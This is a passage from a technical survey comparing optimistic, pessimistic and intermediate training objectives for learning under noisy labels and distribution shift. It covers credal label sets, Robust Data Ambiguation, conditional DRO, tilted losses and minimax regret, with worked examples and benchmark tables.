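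The trainer must also guess $\varepsilon$, and how much a bad guess reduces accuracy depends on how noisy the data are. On a small version of MNIST with 90% correct labels, Shen and Sanghavi's method was 92.4% accurate when it kept 85% of the examples and 90.3% when it kept 75%, compared with 92.5% for ordinary training. With only 30% correct labels, it reached 84.5% when it kept a quarter of the examples but 68.0% when it kept 15%, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues found milder effects on CIFAR-10, where overestimating the noise rate by five percentage points lowered accuracy by about half a point or less. The trainer can set a penalty instead of a fraction, but the right penalty is unknown too. Royset and colleagues chose theirs after trial runs with 12 combinations of settings.

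Even a correct guess doesn't help if the outcomes themselves are random. In the earlier example where every label is 1 with probability 0.9, CVaR moved all predictions to 0.5. Trimming a tenth of the data instead removes all the zeros and moves every prediction to 1. A best-case objective thus makes a model overconfident wherever outcomes depend partly on chance, as in medicine, and the low training loss hides the problem.

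Most of the favourable experiments also use random wrong labels, which are the easiest to detect because nothing about the image predicts them. Shen and Sanghavi also tested systematic errors, which are more realistic, and trimming still worked well. But human annotators make mistakes on confusing images, where a high loss is weaker evidence that the label is wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on real annotators' labels, robust methods such as mean absolute error improved little on plain cross-entropy.

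Those tests used strong features from another dataset, and selecting examples looks more valuable without them. ProMix, the specialised method in the same comparison, builds up a clean set from examples whose recorded label the network predicts with high confidence. This amounts to small-loss selection. ProMix was much more accurate than the linear classifier that ignored the noise and used features learned from the same images. But it also learns from the examples it doesn't select, so only part of this gain can be due to optimism.

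## Optimistic and pessimistic readings of a single label

Discarding a mislabelled example throws away its input along with its label. A trainer who doubts a label can instead keep the example and consider several label distributions for it, which together form a credal set. If the recorded class is $y$, a simple credal set contains every distribution that gives this class a probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

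$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha(y)=\{\,q : q(y)\ge 1-\alpha\,\}.$$

*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that $\alpha=0$ allows only the recorded label, while $\alpha=1$ allows every distribution, which is equivalent to having no label. For values in between, the trainer can again take the best case, the worst case or an average, this time separately for each example.

### Fitting the model and the labels together

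The main argument for the optimistic choice comes from Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*. If a label only narrows the answer down to a set $Y$, he measures the model's loss against the value in $Y$ that fits its prediction $\hat y$ best:

$$\ell_{\text{opt}}(Y,\hat y)=\min_{y\in Y}\ell(\hat y,y).$$

Suppose we fit a straight line to three points. At inputs 1 and 3 the outputs are 2 and 6, but at input 2 we know only that the output lies between 3 and 7. The line $y=2x$ fits the two exact points and gives 4 at input 2, which is inside the interval, so its optimistic loss is zero. Minimising this loss gives both the line and a guess of 4 for the missing value.

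A pessimist measures the error from the farther end of the interval. This error is smallest at the midpoint, 5, so the uncertain point pulls the line upwards. Hüllermeier compares his method with one by Denœux, which averages the likelihood over all the values in the interval and also favours the midpoint. He objects that if we believe the relationship is linear, the possible values are not equally plausible, because some fit a line much better than others.

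The argument depends on the assumption that the true relationship is a straight line. If the true curve passes through 6.5 at input 2, the optimist still chooses 4, and the zero loss does not reveal the error. Hüllermeier accepts this and describes the result as conditional on the model's assumptions.

### Five losses for one label

In a classification example with three classes, suppose the recorded label is class 1, the prediction is $\hat p=(0.3,0.6,0.1)$ and $\alpha=0.1$. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 1.204 if the label is class 1, 0.511 if it is class 2 and 2.303 if it is class 3. Class 1 must get at least 90% of the label's probability, so only the remaining 10% can be assigned freely among the three classes.

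The optimist puts it on class 2, which the model rates most likely, and the expected loss is $0.9\times1.204+0.1\times0.511=1.135$. The pessimist puts it on class 3, for a loss of 1.314. Label smoothing, the neutral choice, spreads it evenly over all three classes (including class 1) and gives 1.217. Hanselle and colleagues write the pessimistic loss as

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\hat p(y)-\alpha\log\min_{k\ne y}\hat p(k).$$

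This formula applies unless the recorded class is the least likely one, in which case the worst label distribution puts all its probability on that class. They prefer this loss to the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a class approaches zero, but their loss does too.

Label relaxation is optimistic too, but it uses the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the credal set to the prediction:

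$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha(y)}\;\sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{\hat p(k)}.$$

If the prediction is in the set, we can choose $q=\hat p$ and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the closest distribution assigns probability exactly $1-\alpha$ to the recorded class and divides the rest among the other classes in proportion to the model's predicted probabilities. In the example, the loss is $0.9\log(0.9/0.3)+0.1\log(0.1/0.7)=0.794$.

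| Loss | Label distribution used | Value | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | (1, 0, 0) | 1.204 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Best expected cross-entropy | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1.135 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Label smoothing | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) | 1.217 | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) |
| Worst expected cross-entropy | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 1.314 | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Label relaxation | (0.9, 0.086, 0.014) | 0.794 | anything with at least 0.9 on class 1 |

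The last column matters more for training than the values do. The best expected cross-entropy still rewards complete certainty, because once class 1 is the most likely class, the optimistic reading puts all the label's probability on it and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A prediction of $(0.92, 0.05, 0.03)$ has a best expected cross-entropy of 0.083 but a label relaxation loss of zero.

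The two optimistic losses differ because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected cross-entropy minus the entropy of the label distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. When the label distribution is fixed, its entropy is constant and does not affect training. Here the loss is also minimised over the label distribution, so subtracting the entropy favours spreading the probability out.

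Hanselle and colleagues define label relaxation by the smallest divergence, as does *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty-aware learning. But their proof that label relaxation fits their general framework uses the smallest expected loss, as if the two losses were the same. With cross-entropy, the proof covers a different method, which does not discourage overconfidence.

### Robust Data Ambiguation

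With a small $\alpha$, these losses do little about a wrong label, since the wrong class keeps at least 90% of the probability. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) therefore enlarges the credal set during training. Its method, Robust Data Ambiguation, treats the recorded class as fully plausible, along with any other class to which the model gives a probability of at least $\beta$. The remaining classes may get a total probability of at most $\alpha$. The loss is again the smallest divergence from the set.

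On most datasets they set $\alpha=0.05$ and lowered $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.6 during training, because early predictions are less reliable. In the example, class 2 is below the threshold at first, and the loss is 0.963. Once $\beta$ reaches 0.6, class 2 becomes plausible and the loss falls to 0.017. The recorded label then has almost no effect on the prediction, and similar images with correct labels can move it towards the true class.

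Lienen and Hüllermeier tested the method on CIFAR images with artificial and human labeling errors. To create random errors, they redrew a share of the labels from all the classes, so a few of the new labels were still correct. To create class-dependent errors, they changed labels to similar classes, such as truck to automobile. The table also includes SOP, which learns extra parameters for the noise in each example.

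| Labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Robust Data Ambiguation | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25% redrawn | 79.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% redrawn | 55.0% | 83.4% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 75% redrawn | 30.0% | 54.3% | 48.1% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 77.9% | 77.4% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% redrawn | 37.2% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 64.3% |
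| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 64.9% | 77.2% | 82.9% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 52.9% | 55.4% | 59.2% | 59.3% |

Robust Data Ambiguation's results are strongest where the label errors are realistic. On two large collections of web images, WebVision and Clothing1M, it beat cross-entropy by about three percentage points, though the cross-entropy figures came from other papers. With 75% of labels redrawn, it was less accurate than generalised cross-entropy, and its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Label relaxation with a fixed set reached only 58% to 60% on CIFAR-10 with half the labels redrawn, so most of the benefit comes from adding classes to the set.

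Keeping the recorded class as a candidate also helped. When Lienen and Hüllermeier instead ignored every example in which another class passed the threshold, accuracy on the worst human labels fell from 82.9% to 76.6%. *SSP-RACL* (2024) applies a similar loss to photographs of the retina and adjusts $\alpha$ to the error rate of each class.

The method needs no information about individual annotators, but it assumes that correct labels dominate among similar images, so that the model gives the true class a high probability before it memorises the wrong label.

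### When optimism reinforces a mistake

An optimistic loss treats a model's confident prediction of another class as evidence against the label, even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the label "deer" is correct, but the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.8, "deer" 0.15 and the other classes 0.05 in total. With the settings above, Robust Data Ambiguation accepts both animals as plausible and the loss is exactly zero, so the correct label no longer corrects the model. Other pictures of deer may still correct it, but not if they look quite different or if annotators labelled most of them as horses.

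A lower threshold makes this more common. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels redrawn, accuracy was 86.0% when the threshold $\beta$ fell to 0.5 by the end of training, 66.1% when it fell to 0.4, and 11.8% when it fell to 0.2. Guessing would give 10%. At a threshold of 0.2, up to five classes can be fully plausible at once, and the labels then provide very little information.

Another problem with the best expected cross-entropy is that, when $\alpha$ is large, a confident error can have a lower loss than a hesitant correct answer. With two classes and $\alpha=0.9$, for example, a model that gives the recorded class a probability of 0.7% has a loss of 0.503, while one that gives it 52.5% has a loss of 0.644. Hüllermeier noticed this and defends it, arguing that a trainer who trusts neither label should prefer a model that separates the classes clearly. That is reasonable if the classes are well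 separated. The problem can't occur with two classes if $\alpha$ is at most a half, or with label relaxation, whose loss is convex in the prediction for a fixed set.

The risk is greatest when the credal set comes entirely from the model. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* builds such sets for unlabelled examples, using the model's most likely class in place of a recorded label, so there is no human judgement to check the model against. *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) criticizes this construction for lacking a quality guarantee and builds the sets with conformal prediction instead.

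### Worst-case labels around an estimate

A pessimist can also start from an estimate of the true label and protect against errors in that estimate. Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for labels from several annotators. Their method combines the model's prediction with each annotator's record using Bayes's rule. Suppose the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, and an annotator who is right 80% of the time says "dog". The estimated probability of "dog" is then

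$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx63\%.$$

The trainer then lets an adversary move some probability, $\varrho$, from one label to the other. Let $P$ be the estimated probability of "dog", $t\ge\frac12$ the model's new prediction for "dog", and 1 minus the probability of the true label the loss. The worst expected loss is

$$(P-\varrho)(1-t)+(1-P+\varrho)\,t,$$

which falls as $t$ rises only if $P>\frac12+\varrho$. With $\varrho=0.1$, an estimate of 63% is enough for the trainer to commit to "dog". With $\varrho=0.15$ it is not, and the best prediction is 50%. Pessimism here makes the trainer commit only to clear cases.

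The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Train two networks briefly on the majority label for each image.
2. Keep the images with the lowest losses, and count how often the annotators give each label to each class.
3. Use these counts and each network's predictions to estimate the true labels.
4. Assign a label only where the likeliest class is far enough ahead of the runner-up.
5. Train each network on the worst label distribution near the labels from the other network, and return to step 3.

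Step 2 selects examples with small losses, so the pessimistic method depends on an optimistic step to estimate how reliable the annotators are. Estimating reliability from the counts also assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the true class. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, the errors also depended on the image, which makes the estimates wrong in a realistic way. They simulated five annotators but used only one label per image.

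| Average error rate | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, conditional DRO | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, conditional DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| 20% | 80.9% | 88.1% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 35% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 69.7% | 86.6% | 38.5% | 54.2% |

These results are very good, but the worst-case objective probably explains only a small part of them. Even at the highest error rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between roughly 85% and 88% as the radius changed. Most of the gain must therefore come from the second network and the careful choice of labels. On CIFAR-100, the method with 20% of labels wrong beat ordinary training on clean labels, so part of its advantage is unrelated to label noise.

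Tests on real annotators' labels don't show a clear winner between optimism and pessimism either. On CIFAR-10N, Lienen and Hüllermeier's Robust Data Ambiguation raised accuracy from about 83% with ordinary training to about 90% on three of the five sets of human labels they used. Guo and colleagues' conditional DRO raised it from about 83% to 88%. On CIFAR-100N, the gains were about six points for Robust Data Ambiguation and seven for conditional DRO. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so small differences between these gains mean little.

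### Training for the worst annotator

Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, do without a tuned radius. They treat every annotator as a possible source of the right labels, and their credal set contains all mixtures of the annotators. As with the groups in Group DRO, the worst mixture is always a single annotator:

$$\min_h\max_j R(h;P_j),$$

where $P_j$ is the distribution with annotator $j$'s labels. If the inputs may also come from several places, such as different hospitals, the maximum runs over all the pairs of a place and an annotator.

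The trainer can then measure the size of the credal set. If each annotator always gives the same label to the same input, the size is the highest rate at which any two of them disagree. With ten annotators, about 375 shared examples are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The rate also limits how accurate any model can be according to all the annotators. If two annotators disagree on 20% of inputs, every classifier contradicts at least one of them on each of those inputs, so its error rate according to one of them is at least 10%.

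Disagreement can also grow when the inputs change, even if the labelers don't. Two radiologists may disagree only about blurred scans, which make up 5% of the scans at one hospital and 40% at another. Their labels look nearly interchangeable at the first hospital but not at the second.

For their estimates, Venkatesh and colleagues assume that annotators label independently given the input, but not that anyone knows the truth or the annotators' error rates. If an annotator's label for the same input can vary, disagreement overstates the size of the credal set. Two people who each make random errors on 20% of yes-or-no questions disagree 32% of the time, even though their label distributions are identical. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because annotators who all make the same error agree, so the credal set offers no protection.

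Minimising the loss on the annotator whose labels the model fits worst makes sense if a minority of experts notice something the others miss, as Venkatesh and colleagues suggest for rare findings in medical images. It is a bad idea if one annotator is careless. Suppose two annotators always answer a yes-or-no question correctly and a third answers at random. Compared with predicting 50%, favouring the right answer increases the cross-entropy loss on the third annotator's labels, and favouring the wrong answer increases it on everyone's, so the worst-case model predicts 50% for everything. Minimising the average loss would give the right answer a probability of 83%. Venkatesh and colleagues tested their bounds and estimates only on synthetic distributions, so there is no evidence yet that their objective produces better classifiers.

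### Keeping both readings

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train a network for the best and the worst case at the same time. The network has two output layers on a shared body. One layer minimises the lowest expected cross-entropy over each credal label, and the other minimises the highest. The prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures how much uncertainty the annotations leave.

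If 35 of 50 annotators call an image a cat, the credal label contains every distribution that gives "cat" at least 70%. A sufficiently flexible network would learn an optimistic output of 100% and a pessimistic output of 70%, so the distance between them, 0.3, would match the share of annotators who disagreed. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 annotations per image, the method was 87.0% accurate, the same as an ensemble of five networks. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.9%, compared with 4.3% for the ensemble.

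Wang and Chau prove a bound on the averaged prediction's expected loss that holds if every credal set contains the true label distribution. In the cat example, the true share of annotators who would say "cat" must be at least 70%. An observed share is too high about as often as it is too low, so this condition will often fail for ambiguous images. Wang and Chau acknowledge that the condition need not hold with finitely many annotations. More annotators would reduce this sampling error but wouldn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If all 50 label a wolf as a dog, the credal set contains only "dog", and both outputs learn the wrong answer without any sign of uncertainty.

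## Objectives between the average and the extremes

A trainer can also treat the stance as a matter of degree. Hurwicz's rule does this by mixing the best and worst cases, but it ignores everything in between. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, adapt a rule from economics, called smooth ambiguity aversion, that takes every case into account. The trainer spreads belief $\pi$ over the possible distributions, as a neutral trainer would, but passes each risk through an increasing, convex function $\phi$ before averaging:

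$$\min_h\int\phi\big(R(h;Q)\big)\,d\pi(Q).$$

Without $\phi$, this average reduces to the risk under a single mixture. Including $\phi$ gives large risks disproportionate weight. Suppose one model has risks of 0.1 and 0.5 under two equally likely distributions, and another has a risk of 0.3 under both. Without $\phi$, the trainer is indifferent because both models average 0.3. With $\phi(r)=r^2$, the models score 0.13 and 0.09, so the trainer prefers the second, whose risk is steadier. When $\phi$ is exponential, a single parameter sets the degree of caution, from the plain average at one extreme to the worst case at the other.

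### The exponential tilt

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, use the same exponential on the losses of individual examples. For a tilt $t\neq0$, the objective is

$$R_t(h)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\ell_i}\Big).$$

Its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. Each extra unit of loss therefore multiplies an example's weight by $e^t$, so a positive tilt is pessimistic and a negative one optimistic. The tilted loss approaches the largest loss as $t\to\infty$, the average as $t\to0$ and the smallest loss as $t\to-\infty$. With losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0, the results are:

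| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight on the loss of 4.0 | Weight on the loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.006 | 0.29 |
| 0 (average) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A positive tilt is a form of DRO in which the adversary may choose any weights but pays for moving away from equal ones:

$$\max_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac1t\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\Big\}.$$

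The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's weights and equal weights. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights summing to 1, gives $\log(nq_i)=t\ell_i-tR_t$, so the weights are proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. Substituting these weights back gives $R_t$. In the example with $t=1$, the expected loss under the adversary's weights is 3.68 and the divergence is 1.20, so $R_t$ is 2.48. For a negative tilt, the trainer picks the weights that minimise the expected loss plus the divergence divided by $|t|$.

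With a fixed penalty, unlike a fixed radius, how far the adversary shifts the weights depends on the losses. If all five losses were a tenth as large, a tilt of 1 would put only 27% of the weight on the largest. The same $t$ therefore shifts the weights less as training reduces the losses.

For small $t$, the tilted loss is roughly the average loss plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses. A slight positive tilt therefore penalises spread, much as optimising the worst case over a small divergence ball does, and a slight negative tilt rewards it. Li and colleagues show that a positive tilt keeps a convex problem convex, but the curvature can grow in proportion to $t$, so a large positive $t$ requires smaller training steps.

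With the records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 and squared loss, tilts of about −0.01, 0, 0.013 and 0.05 give estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Larger tilts bring the estimate closer to the worst-case estimate of 5. The estimate changes smoothly with the tilt, but it is hard to tell in advance what a tilt of 0.013 would protect against. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) avoids this question by treating the tilt as a training aid and keeping low ordinary risk on new data as the goal.

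### A test with groups

The tilt can also act on the average losses of known groups, weighted by their shares of the data. As $t\to\infty$, this becomes the Group DRO objective. Hanselle and colleagues tested objectives between the average loss and Group DRO on Waterbirds. They recalculated $t$ for every batch, rather than fixing it, to reach a chosen concentration of the group weights. This kept the tilt from fading as the losses fell. The setting $s$ controls the strength of the tilt, from 1 (ERM) to 0 (all the weight on the worst group in the batch). The table shows averages over three random seeds.

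| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.6% | 91.0% |
| Tilt, $s=0.75$ | 80.8% | 93.3% |
| Tilt, $s=0.5$ | 81.7% | 93.6% |
| Tilt, $s=0.25$ | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| Tilt, $s=0$ (closed-form Group DRO) | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| Group DRO with gradual weight updates | 81.4% | 92.8% |
| Equal group weights | 80.6% | 92.9% |

The intermediate tilt of 0.25 had the highest worst-group accuracy. Its advantage over the tilt at $s=1$, which reproduces ERM, was significant ($p=0.02$), but its 2.7-point lead over the closed-form limit was not ($p=0.14$). It was also the best of three intermediate settings, which slightly inflates its result.

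The closed-form limit was also handicapped because the smallest group is so rare that about a fifth of the batches contained none of its images, and on those batches the closed form put all its weight on another group. The usual Group DRO algorithm carries its group weights over from one batch to the next, and it came within a point of the best tilt. These results are good evidence for taking groups into account, but they give little reason to prefer a moderately pessimistic objective to the full worst case.

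Hanselle and colleagues tilted by individual losses, without groups, on their other two tasks. When they chose the settings on data without the shift, the error was slightly higher than with ERM, at 26.0% on corrupted images and 49.2% on harmlessness judgments.

### Ignoring the rarest perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that a tilt has no clear relationship to the robustness it produces, and that its gradients become unstable in neural networks when $t$ is large. They propose a setting with a plainer meaning. Adversarial training protects an image against every small perturbation, while training with random noise protects it on average. Their method protects it against all but a fraction $\tau$ of the perturbations. For a perturbation $\delta$ drawn at random from the allowed set, the loss on an example is

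$$\min\big\{u:\Pr_\delta[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\le u]\ge1-\tau\big\}.$$

Suppose the loss is 10 for 1% of the perturbations and 0.2 for the rest. The average is about 0.3 and the worst case is 10. With a tolerance of $\tau=0.05$, the new loss is 0.2, because fewer than 5% of the perturbations have the higher loss.

This quantile is awkward to minimise, so the algorithm minimises its tightest convex upper bound, the CVaR of the perturbation losses. It estimates the CVaR from random perturbations, which takes much less computation than searching for the worst one. Unlike the quantile, however, CVaR accounts for the size of rare, large losses. In the example, the worst 5% of perturbations have an average loss of 2.16, over ten times the quantile.

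As part of the theoretical case for the method, Robey and colleagues show that, for two classes with normally distributed inputs, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. The corresponding gap for full adversarial robustness does not vanish as $d$ grows.

Robustness to most perturbations is easy to achieve for a linear classifier in high dimensions because most perturbations are nearly harmless. Only movement in one direction can do harm, and a random perturbation from a high-dimensional ball hardly moves the input in any particular direction. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a small colour photograph, 99% of random perturbations move the input less than about 4% of the ball's radius in the harmful direction, while an adversary can move it the full radius.

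*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim that probabilistic robustness needs no more data than ERM, while adversarial robustness can need arbitrarily more. The underlying theorem covers only specially constructed model classes and a range of tolerances. If the tolerance is too small, probabilistic robustness can still need as much data as adversarial robustness.

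In tests on CIFAR-10, perturbations could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table's middle column gives the share of images the model classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Original images | 99% of random perturbations | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Tilted loss | 93.2% | 76.5% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
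| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The method kept nearly all of ERM's ordinary accuracy and was clearly the best against random perturbations, but it had almost no resistance to attacks. This makes it a good choice for a camera with a noisy sensor but a very poor choice for a spam filter. Smaller tolerances improved resistance to attacks but lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Comparing each loss with the best achievable

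All these objectives still treat a high loss as a sign that the model is doing badly. Sometimes it only means that the task is hard. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, therefore subtract the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on each distribution:

$$\min_h\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\Big[R(h;Q)-\inf_{h'}R(h';Q)\Big].$$

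The difference in brackets is the regret. In their example, the trainer must estimate a number with squared loss. The number is always 0.1 under the distribution $P_1$, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under $P_2$. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss under $P_1$ | Loss under $P_2$ | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
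| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because this lowers the loss under $P_2$ by 0.03, although 0.25 of the loss under $P_2$ is due to chance. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, which is almost as good under $P_2$ and much better under $P_1$. If any number is allowed, DRO chooses 0.5 and ignores $P_1$, while minimax regret chooses 0.3, halfway between the two means.

If one group's labels contain many random errors, every model has a high loss on that group, and DRO will concentrate on it. Subtracting that group's lowest achievable loss removes the part that no model can avoid. Słowik and Bottou similarly propose subtracting a reference loss for each group.

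The regret rule has a weakness of its own, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models:

| Model | Loss under $P_1$ | Loss under $P_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | slightly over 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly over 0.5 |

Minimax regret chooses B, though C is far better under $P_2$ and almost equal under $P_1$. DRO chooses C, which seems right. A's perfect score under $P_1$ gives both B and C high regret there. If we remove A, minimax regret switches to C, so its choice between B and C depends on whether A is included, even though neither rule would choose A.

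Minimax regret also has a statistical advantage over DRO. With squared loss and a convex class of models, the sampling error in its guarantee shrinks like $1/n$, while DRO's worst-case loss may approach its optimum only at about $1/\sqrt n$. The rate for regret is faster because much of the random noise cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's on the same data.

The price is extra computation. For a finite list of distributions, the algorithm works as follows:

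1. Train a separate model for each distribution to find its best achievable loss.
2. Give all the distributions equal weight.
3. Train a model on the weighted mixture.
4. Increase the weights of the distributions where this model has high regret.
5. Return to step 3, and in the end choose at random among the models from all the rounds.

Agarwal and Zhang suggest about $n^2$ rounds, which is far too many for a large network. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops faster methods for the same objective. If a network can fit every training example perfectly, the best achievable training loss is zero on every distribution. Minimax regret then reduces to DRO unless the trainer estimates the reference losses on held-out data.

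### Letting the user choose later

The right degree of caution may also depend on who uses the model. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, imagine an engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. In seminar slides on the same approach, Muandet (2025), in *Imprecise Generalisation*, separates the decision about which distribution matters from the statistical work of fitting a model to it. Training usually combines the two, but the engineer can do the fitting and leave the decision to the doctor.

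Singh and colleagues do this by giving the model an extra input $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that one network contains a whole range of attitudes. At $\lambda=0$ it should minimise the average loss over the training domains (here, the hospitals), and at $\lambda=1$ the loss on the worst one. In between, it should minimise the CVaR over the worst $1-\lambda$ of the domains. Training repeats these steps:

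1. Draw several values of $\lambda$.
2. Run the model with each value and compute the CVaR of its domain losses at that $\lambda$.
3. Find the weighting of these objectives whose combined gradient is shortest.
4. Take a small step against that gradient.

Unless the shortest gradient is zero, a small enough step improves the objectives for all the sampled values at once, so the trainer doesn't have to decide which attitudes matter most. A simpler method draws $\lambda$ uniformly, but Singh and colleagues object that this treats ignorance as a belief that all attitudes are equally likely. They also prove that if the model is flexible enough, any distribution that covers the whole range leads to the best model for every $\lambda$. Their objection therefore matters mainly when the network isn't flexible enough to perform well for every $\lambda$.

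They measured how far each model fell short of the best one for the user's chosen $\lambda$, and reported the largest shortfall over all $\lambda$. On bike rental data divided into eight domains by season and year, the largest shortfall was 4.81 for a model trained for the average and 0.66 for one trained for the worst case. Drawing $\lambda$ uniformly gave 0.72, and the full method gave 0.42. Training only for the worst case therefore achieved most of the full method's improvement over average training.

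The method assumes that the doctor knows which $\lambda$ to choose, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to know. They also deliberately leave out optimism, because users who could set the domain weights freely might favour the easy domains. A doctor who suspects that one hospital's records are full of errors can therefore choose a more cautious objective, but can't choose to give that hospital's data less weight.

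## Did the mismatch arise before or after training?

Suppose one doctor distrusts a hospital's records and another expects unfamiliar patients. Both have training data that differ from what the model will meet, but they need opposite corrections. The main theoretical rule for telling such cases apart depends on when the mismatch arises. Blanchet and colleagues argue for pessimism if it arises after training, and for optimism if it is already in the training data. Hanselle and colleagues follow this rule in their framework, but they recommend optimism only for "potentially correctable contamination".

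### Two games

Blanchet and colleagues describe each case as a game against an adversary. If the shift comes after training, the trainer picks a model first and the adversary then picks the test distribution:

$$\inf_h\;\sup_{P_{\text{test}}\in\mathcal U} R(h;P_{\text{test}}).$$

With contamination, the adversary moves first and turns $P^*$ into some $P_{\text{train}}$ from a set $\mathcal A$ of possible contaminated versions. The trainer then picks a rule $\hat h$ that turns the sample into a model:

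$$\sup_{P_{\text{train}}\in\mathcal A}\;\inf_{\hat h}\;\mathbb E_{P_n\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[R(\hat h(P_n);P^*)\big].$$

Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can respond to the first player's move. In *Automatic Outlier Rectification*, Blanchet and colleagues add that an adversary who contaminates the data doesn't know which model the trainer will choose, whereas someone who attacks a deployed model may have full access to it.

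The best estimate can depend on whether the data change before or after training. Suppose six clean records are all 0, and an adversary may change up to two of them to 10. If the adversary changes two before training, the trainer sees 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. A trainer who knows that the clean records are all equal and that at most two are wrong can infer that the correct estimate is 0. If the change happens after training, the trainer sees six zeros but has to prepare for a test set with up to two 10s. The estimate 0 could then have an average squared loss of 33.3, while the estimate 3.33 minimizes the worst-case loss, at 22.2.

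But moving second only helps if the trainer can tell what the adversary did. Suppose six clean records are either all 0 or all 10, and the adversary changes three of them to the other value. The trainer sees three 0s and three 10s in either case. An optimistic trainer who may discard half the records can fit either value perfectly, but may be off by 10. An estimate of 5 is off by 5 in both cases, so a worst-case choice can still make sense after the adversary has moved.

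A real trainer needs a rule that works without knowing $P^*$, but the contamination game leaves out this difficulty. Its infimum lets the trainer choose a rule for one particular $P^*$, and the best such rule ignores the data and always returns the best model for $P^*$. Blanchet and colleagues offer the game mainly as motivation, and the standards they review for judging robust estimators are pessimistic. One standard is an estimator's largest expected loss over all the allowed contaminations, and another is the smallest worst-case loss that any estimator can achieve.

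Who moves last also depends on what counts as a move. In *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a decision-maker receives signals from a source of fixed but unknown quality. She commits to a rule for turning signals into beliefs before she sees any signals, so she chooses the rule that minimises her largest regret over the possible sources. A trainer who chooses an algorithm before looking at the data is in a similar position, even if the data are already contaminated.

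These two views are compatible. A trainer can choose the rule pessimistically and end up with one that ignores outliers, such as the median.

### Why an unrestricted worst case chases outliers

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, reject the optimistic min-min objective as an answer to contamination, calling it "antithetical to a robust formulation". They object that its supporters justify it indirectly, by showing that it reproduces well-known robust estimators. They want to derive protection against contamination from a worst-case guarantee instead.

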